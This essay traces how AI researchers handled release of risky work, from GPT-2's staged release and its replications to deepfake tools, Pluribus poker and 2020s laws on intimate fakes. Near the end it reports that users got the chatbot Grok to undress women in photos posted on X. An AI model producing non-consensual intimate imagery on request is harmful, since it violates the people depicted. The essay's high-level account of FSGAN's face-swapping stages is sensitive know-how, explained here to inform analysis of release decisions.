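The delay depended on no one else publishing an equivalent model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to try. That spring he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on computers that Google let him use for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after discussions with other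 researchers. He also wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that his copy had turned out to be significantly worse than the original.

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size model, but two master's students at Brown University published one later that month. In *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), they reported that they had no previous experience with language models and had adapted Grover's code. Google provided about $50,000 worth of computing. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that a great many people could do the same, so withholding the original offered little protection.

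Most people couldn't have copied GPT-2 this way, because it took $50,000 of computing. A government or a large criminal group could have, and those were the users OpenAI couldn't monitor. After August, anyone else could download the Brown model. Leahy's decision shows that a laboratory can sometimes persuade others to withhold their copies, but it has to persuade all of them, because a single public copy ends the delay.

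The replication also produced a useful dataset. OpenAI had not released its training data, so the Brown students built and published their own version, OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month. Still, because OpenAI withheld GPT-2, ordinary researchers had to redo work that OpenAI had already done.

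By November, withholding the full model protected even less, because Salesforce had published CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained Megatron-LM. OpenAI called the final step a test case, which was fair, because by then it could serve as an example to other laboratories but could hardly keep the technology away from anyone.

### Was the publicity a mistake?

Many critics objected less to the delay than to how OpenAI announced it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, and on the day of the announcement they published many stories about an AI too dangerous to release. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called one such headline "overwrought". OpenAI itself said the coverage also prompted the discussion of misuse that it later found on forums.

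Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine *The Gradient*, thought that wide publicity was a better defence against deceptive technology than secrecy. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be altered are harder to fool. He argued that Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from pictures because few knew this was possible, while Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2, or at least commit to a date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

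The Cornell survey suggests that awareness had not spread far by the autumn. When readers explained their ratings, some said they suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Others noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Awareness can probably be taught, though. Solaiman and colleagues cited an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance at spotting machine-written text, while students who had first gone through some examples did much better. That supports Zhang's view of what protects people, but a laboratory can teach people with samples without publishing its model.

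### The value of a precedent

The February announcement had described GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal for more dangerous models, and the staged release had some success in that role. Grover's developers and Hugging Face explicitly adopted similar approaches that year. Another company, AI21 Labs, released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, on shared norms for what researchers should publish, when and to whom.

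*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outsiders audit a model during its staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. This would fix a weakness in OpenAI's agreement, which let the company choose its examiners and review their manuscripts.

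But staging works only if the developer can keep the later stages secret. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service, intending to publish the model itself later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the model after 12 days, and estimates that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

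### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark returned to the subject in *Import AI 375* (2024), when he was at Anthropic. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later. He said the most disruptive use so far was people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He thought OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, whereas misuse spread once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone to use.

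The closest thing to evidence about an immediate release is what happened after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2. By Clark's account, serious misuse came only with better models, so publishing the full model nine months earlier would probably have done little harm. The delay might have helped people prepare, but the Cornell readers give little sign that the general public had done so.

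Clark also regretted that OpenAI had done too few experiments. For instance, it had warned that people might use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but never tested whether the model could do this. He considered the study of fake news a helpful exception.

His other criticisms are less convincing. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong, and gave CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples. OpenGPT-2 fits this explanation fairly well. But Grover's developers initially withheld their own largest models, and Salesforce tried a process based on the Partnership on AI's work before publishing CTRL. Both groups seem to have been following OpenAI's example more than rebelling against it.

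He also calculated that a model like GPT-2, which he generously assumed had cost $100,000 to train in 2019, would cost at most $500 in 2024. He wrote that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. That is a strong argument against trying to restrict a model permanently, but OpenAI only wanted to delay this one. A short delay can be worthwhile if someone has a specific use for the time.

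Clark still agreed with one part of the 2019 announcement, its call for governments to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He had become more sceptical of policies designed around one confident prediction, including licences for developing AI.

### Restricted release in 2026

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that the company had limited its most capable model to a consortium called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the consortium was supposed to strengthen existing software before such abilities became common. Its members included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers as part of the project. *Claude Mythos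 Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page document, the first it had published for a model it was not selling.

By September Anthropic was selling a later model to the public. The unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that it comes in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it.

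OpenAI divided GPT-2's release by model size, while Anthropic divides access by user and type of request. Anthropic also lets customers use its models without giving them copies, so it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access later. OpenAI could do neither once people had downloaded GPT-2. Glasswing's members could use the delay to repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. In 2019 OpenAI's partners could study how readily people believed fake news, but they had no comparable way to fix the problem.

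## Who published deepfake tools, who withheld a poker program, and why?

Releasing GPT-2 one size at a time was only one of many ways to publish risky research. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, described many others that July. Aviv Ovadya worked at the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone at the University of Cambridge, and their subject was images, video, audio and text that software generates or alters. They argued that researchers have three things to decide:

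- **Content** is what they release. It could be a finished program, source code, a trained model or just a paper describing the idea.
- **Timing** is when they release it. They could do so immediately, on a fixed date, in stages, or after an event such as another group publishing the same thing.
- **Distribution** is who gets it. It could be everyone, people who apply, or organisations that have passed an audit.

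Clark summarised these choices in issue 157, along with the paper's recommendations to assess risks with outside experts, build a community that takes them seriously, and fund institutions to manage vetting and release. He left out its account of how research leads to harm, which explains why the choices matter. To misuse a technique, people have to know about it, be able to use it and find it worth the trouble. A finished program helps everyone, including people who lack the skill to build one from a paper. Face2Face, which transfers one person's expressions to another person's face in a video, was three years old by then. Its developers had kept the code private, and nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone compared access to a ratchet because, once widened, it generally can't be narrowed again.

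They didn't say when researchers should withhold their work, and they acknowledged the difficulties. Two papers that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, progress often comes in steps so small that no one can tell where to stop publishing, and a rival may publish anyway. Restrictions can also concentrate power in the few groups that have access.

### DeepNude

In issue 154 Clark covered DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nude images. Its creator took it down after a report by Samantha Cole of Vice led to an outcry, but other people had already built the same feature into their own software and spread it online. A couple of days later the creator published the code, arguing that keeping it private was pointless when so many copies existed.

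Critics of OpenAI had made a similar argument about GPT-2, and it is reasonable when somebody else has made the copies independently. But the copies of DeepNude existed because its creator had offered the finished app to anyone who wanted it. Publishing the code made things worse, since programmers could now study and improve it. GPT-2 also had plenty of legitimate uses to weigh against the risk, whereas it is hard to think of any for DeepNude.

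Clark partly blamed the publication norms of AI research. He wrote that apps like DeepNude are fairly easy to make once pre-trained networks are available, and that the norms ensure they always are. He wanted new norms, but those would have had little influence on DeepNude's creator, who was releasing an app and didn't need researchers' approval. They might have affected the people who published the underlying networks, but most of them were doing general work on images and had no particular reason to expect this use.

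### FSGAN and the case for publishing

*FSGAN* (Nirkin, Keller and Hassner, 2019), which describes a face-swapping program, made a case for publishing. Earlier programs typically needed thousands of pictures of a person to put that person's face into a video. FSGAN removed that requirement by training on videos of many other people, from which it learned how faces in general change as they turn and move.

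It works in three stages. One network redraws the first person's face with the pose and expression of the person in the video, making large turns in several small steps. Another fills in missing parts of the face, such as those hair covered in the original picture. A third blends the result into the scene so that skin colour and lighting match.

Clark wrote in issue 161 that the results were significantly more realistic than those of earlier programs, but the measurements are more mixed. On 500 test videos, FSGAN's error in head pose averaged 2.49 degrees, against 4.05 for the popular DeepFakes program, and FSGAN also copied expressions more accurately. But the two were equal at preserving the person's identity and almost equal on a standard score of image quality, at 0.51 and 0.50. Nirkin and colleagues noted that this score misses small flaws that human eyes are very sensitive to. The bigger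 change was in convenience, since users no longer had to collect pictures and train a model for each victim.

The team thought it was of "paramount importance" to publish such methods, because publication would push other researchers to develop ways of detecting fakes and lawmakers to set clear policies. They argued that suppression would leave the methods in the hands of a few people without stopping their development, and might "blindside policy makers" when someone misused them.

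Clark accepted that publishing could help research on detection. He doubted that it would help policy without an accompanying campaign, and expected lawmakers to be surprised anyway. He seems right, since few legislators read computer vision papers and the team's paper included no plan for reaching them.

The detection argument is better, but as with GPT-2, people who build detectors mainly need examples of fakes. That October, Facebook released about 5,000 real and altered videos of actors who had agreed to have their faces changed, for use in a detection contest. Researchers had to register to get the videos, because they could also help someone make fakes that evade detection. Clark thought even slight hurdles like this could greatly reduce bad behaviour. But a detector trained on one kind of fake may miss another, so its developers also need to hear about new methods.

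The FSGAN team described an improved version in *FSGANv2* (Nirkin, Keller and Hassner, 2022). It would be hard to say at what point such improvements made the work too dangerous to publish.

### Cloned voices and invented faces

Developers of voice cloning tools could choose how much to restrict their use. Issue 159 covered an independent researcher who had published code that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. Clark found the results a little unconvincing, partly because much of the training data came from people reading audiobooks, but he expected others to build better versions. The company Lyrebird also offered voice cloning, but it required users to speak particular phrases. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that this made it harder to clone someone's voice without their consent. A company can build such a check into its own service, but anyone who downloads open code can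 remove it.

In an article that Clark covered in issue 161, the psychologist Jordan Peterson wrote that anyone could now produce believable audio of him saying anything, and asked how people could possibly fight that. Clark thought alarmed celebrities would at least make the public aware of the problem. Publicity can also give ideas to people who want to misuse a technology, but companies may not pay for defences until the public is worried. Ovadya and Whittlestone discussed this conflict and didn't claim to resolve it.

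Issue 165 described a website offering 100,000 generated pictures of people who didn't exist. Its creators had taken more than 29,000 photographs of 69 models. Clark was pleased that the models had agreed to this use, but less pleased about what free pictures would do to photographers' pay. The models' consent doesn't protect people whom the pictures deceive. Someone setting up a fake account used to need a photograph of a real person, which a suspicious reader could trace with an image search, but a generated face has no original to find.

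In issue 166 Clark covered a paper on "sophisbots", future programs that would pass as people on social media. Researchers at Stanford, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Toronto recommended better detection, ways to trace where content came from, and laws against malicious uses. Their work was speculative, but two of their proposals would also help with present-day fakes.

In issue 156, Clark had also written about software that deletes people and objects from videos, and had advised readers to "be prepared to disbelieve everything you see online". That advice is risky, because if people disbelieve everything, someone caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that supporters of a coup in Gabon had justified it partly by alleging that a video was fake, and that similar allegations had helped to clear a Malaysian minister.

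In June, Clark testified about deepfakes to the House Intelligence Committee on OpenAI's behalf. He wrote in *Import AI 151* that he had tried to explain how useful AI was while arguing for measures to make society more resilient to cheap fake media. To prepare, he had asked the AI community for suggestions through a public online form, which drew about 25 responses. As an example of how cheap fakes were becoming, the same issue reported that researchers connected with the United Nations had spent $7.80 training a language model to write speeches in the style of its General Assembly.

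### How Pluribus learned poker

Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University kept the code for Pluribus private, although it can't produce fake media. They designed the program to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player has two hidden cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the others, and can bet any amount up to all their chips.

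Programs had already beaten professionals at the two-player game by approximating a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows such a strategy can't lose on average. That guarantee disappears with more players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm illustrated this with a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and try to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and if each player picks a different one, they probably won't end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for an equilibrium and tried to build a program that beat people.

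Pluribus learned a basic strategy, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself. It began by playing at random. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse it would have done with each of its other options, and added the difference to that option's running total, called regret. It then chose options with higher regret more often.

Suppose the program is equally likely to fold, call or raise, and the results would be 0, −60 and +120 chips. The average is 20, so the regrets, each result minus the average, are −20, −80 and +100. In the standard version of the method, a program chooses options in proportion to their positive total regrets, so next time it always raises. If its opponents then have better cards and the results would be 0, −30 and −60, folding would have saved 60 chips compared with raising, and calling would have saved 30. The totals are now 40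 for folding, −50 for calling and 100 for raising, so the program will raise five times in seven and fold twice in seven. Over a huge number of hands, it arrives at a mixture of choices that opponents find hard to predict.

The full game has far too many situations for this, so Brown and Sandholm had Pluribus treat similar hands as identical and consider at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Because the resulting blueprint was rather crude, Pluribus used it mainly in the first round of betting. After that, it searched a few moves ahead for a better strategy.

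Chess programs also search ahead, but hidden information makes this harder. In rock-paper-scissors, if you assume your opponent will choose at random, all three moves look equally good. You might then always play rock, until your opponent notices and always plays paper. To avoid this mistake, Pluribus's search let every player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets wouldn't give away its actual cards.

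### How strong was Pluribus?

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments of 10,000 hands each, against professionals who had all won more than $1 million at poker. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played five people at a time, drawn from a group of 13, over 12 days. The players shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. The copies could not tell whom they were playing, so they couldn't work together against the human. Facebook (2019) also reported a later match of the same kind against Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best player in the world at this game.

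The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand. The table gives Pluribus's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck.

| Opponents | Pluribus's winnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 48 | 25 |
| Elias | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger | 5 | 10 |

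With a big blind of $100, 48 thousandths is $4.80 a hand, which is a very high win rate against professionals. But the standard errors are large, and a 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97. That result is only just significant, and only because Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which can detect a win but not a loss. Elias and Ferguson together lost 32 thousandths a hand, with a standard error of 15, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Loeliger's result is indistinguishable from a draw. Pluribus was probably better than most of the professionals it played, but these matches don't establish that it was better than the best of them.

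Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who wasn't involved, was impressed. He told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that it hadn't been clear that two-player techniques would be enough to reach the highest professional level with six players.

The $144 spent on computing for Pluribus covered the eight days on one server that produced the blueprint. Facebook called the low cost powerful evidence that research with modest resources could still advance the field. But $144 was the cost of a single run, and Sandholm's team had been working on computer poker for more than 16 years. Poker also has exact rules, so a program can generate its own practice hands, while a language model has to learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In his December item on Facebook's Hanabi program, Clark similarly concluded that search can greatly improve a program if it has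 enough information to simulate the game.

### Why the code stayed private

Brown and Sandholm said they withheld Pluribus's code because people play poker commercially, so the risks of releasing it outweighed the benefits. Online players can't see who they are playing against, and Pluribus needed only two ordinary processors during a game, so anyone with the code could have used it to cheat. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse. Instead of the code, the team published pseudocode, an outline of the program's main steps that a skilled programmer could follow but a casual cheat couldn't run.

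This was a sensible compromise, because other scientists could check and build on the ideas, while the people most likely to misuse a free download would have had to do a lot of work first. It offered less protection against a well-funded group of cheats, who could easily afford the programmers and the $144.

Protecting poker may not have been the only motive. Brown told Business Insider that the researchers withheld the code "in part" because of its effect on the poker community. He and Sandholm had stakes in Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, two companies with exclusive licences to earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory. That code made up most of Pluribus, so releasing Pluribus would have given away what the companies had licensed. Strategic Machine was applying the technology to poker, among other uses. Strategy Robot worked on defence and intelligence, although Carnegie Mellon University's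 *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) promised that nobody would use the code written specifically for poker in defence work. The researchers disclosed all this, but as with OpenAI after the Microsoft deal, an outsider can't tell how much business interests, rather than caution, influenced the decision.

The developers' choices compare as follows:

| Project | Content | Timing | Distribution |
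|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four models of increasing size | Over nine months | Research partners, then everyone |
| DeepNude | A finished app, then its code | Code released days after the app's withdrawal | Everyone |
| FSGAN | A detailed account of the method | No deliberate delay | Everyone |
| Voice cloning | Working code | No deliberate delay | Everyone |
| Pluribus | A paper and pseudocode | No deliberate delay | Everyone, but earlier code only to two companies |

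Developers' caution didn't match the seriousness of the harm very well. The Pluribus team withheld code that threatened the income of online poker players and websites, while DeepNude's creator released everything, even though the program threatened any woman with a photograph online. One explanation is that Pluribus came from a university and a large company with reputations to protect. Another is that its team could predict exactly who would misuse the program and how, while general work on images and voices has many good uses and its victims are harder to foresee.

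### Intimate fakes and the law

In September 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent, although much of the public debate that year was about fakes of politicians and celebrities. The frauds and political fakes came later. In January 2024 someone used a cloned voice of President Biden in phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

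Meanwhile, apps like DeepNude became an industry. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By January 2026 people didn't need a special website. They were getting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs posted on the social network X.

The United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, making it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law helps victims only after somebody has published a picture, and by then others may have saved it.

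The European Union has also banned nudification apps. The European Commission announced that the ban, added to the EU's AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too. The ban can make the apps harder to sell, advertise and find, which matters because most people who used them couldn't have built one. But it can't recall the code that DeepNude's creator posted in 2019, and people can still run such programs on their own computers.
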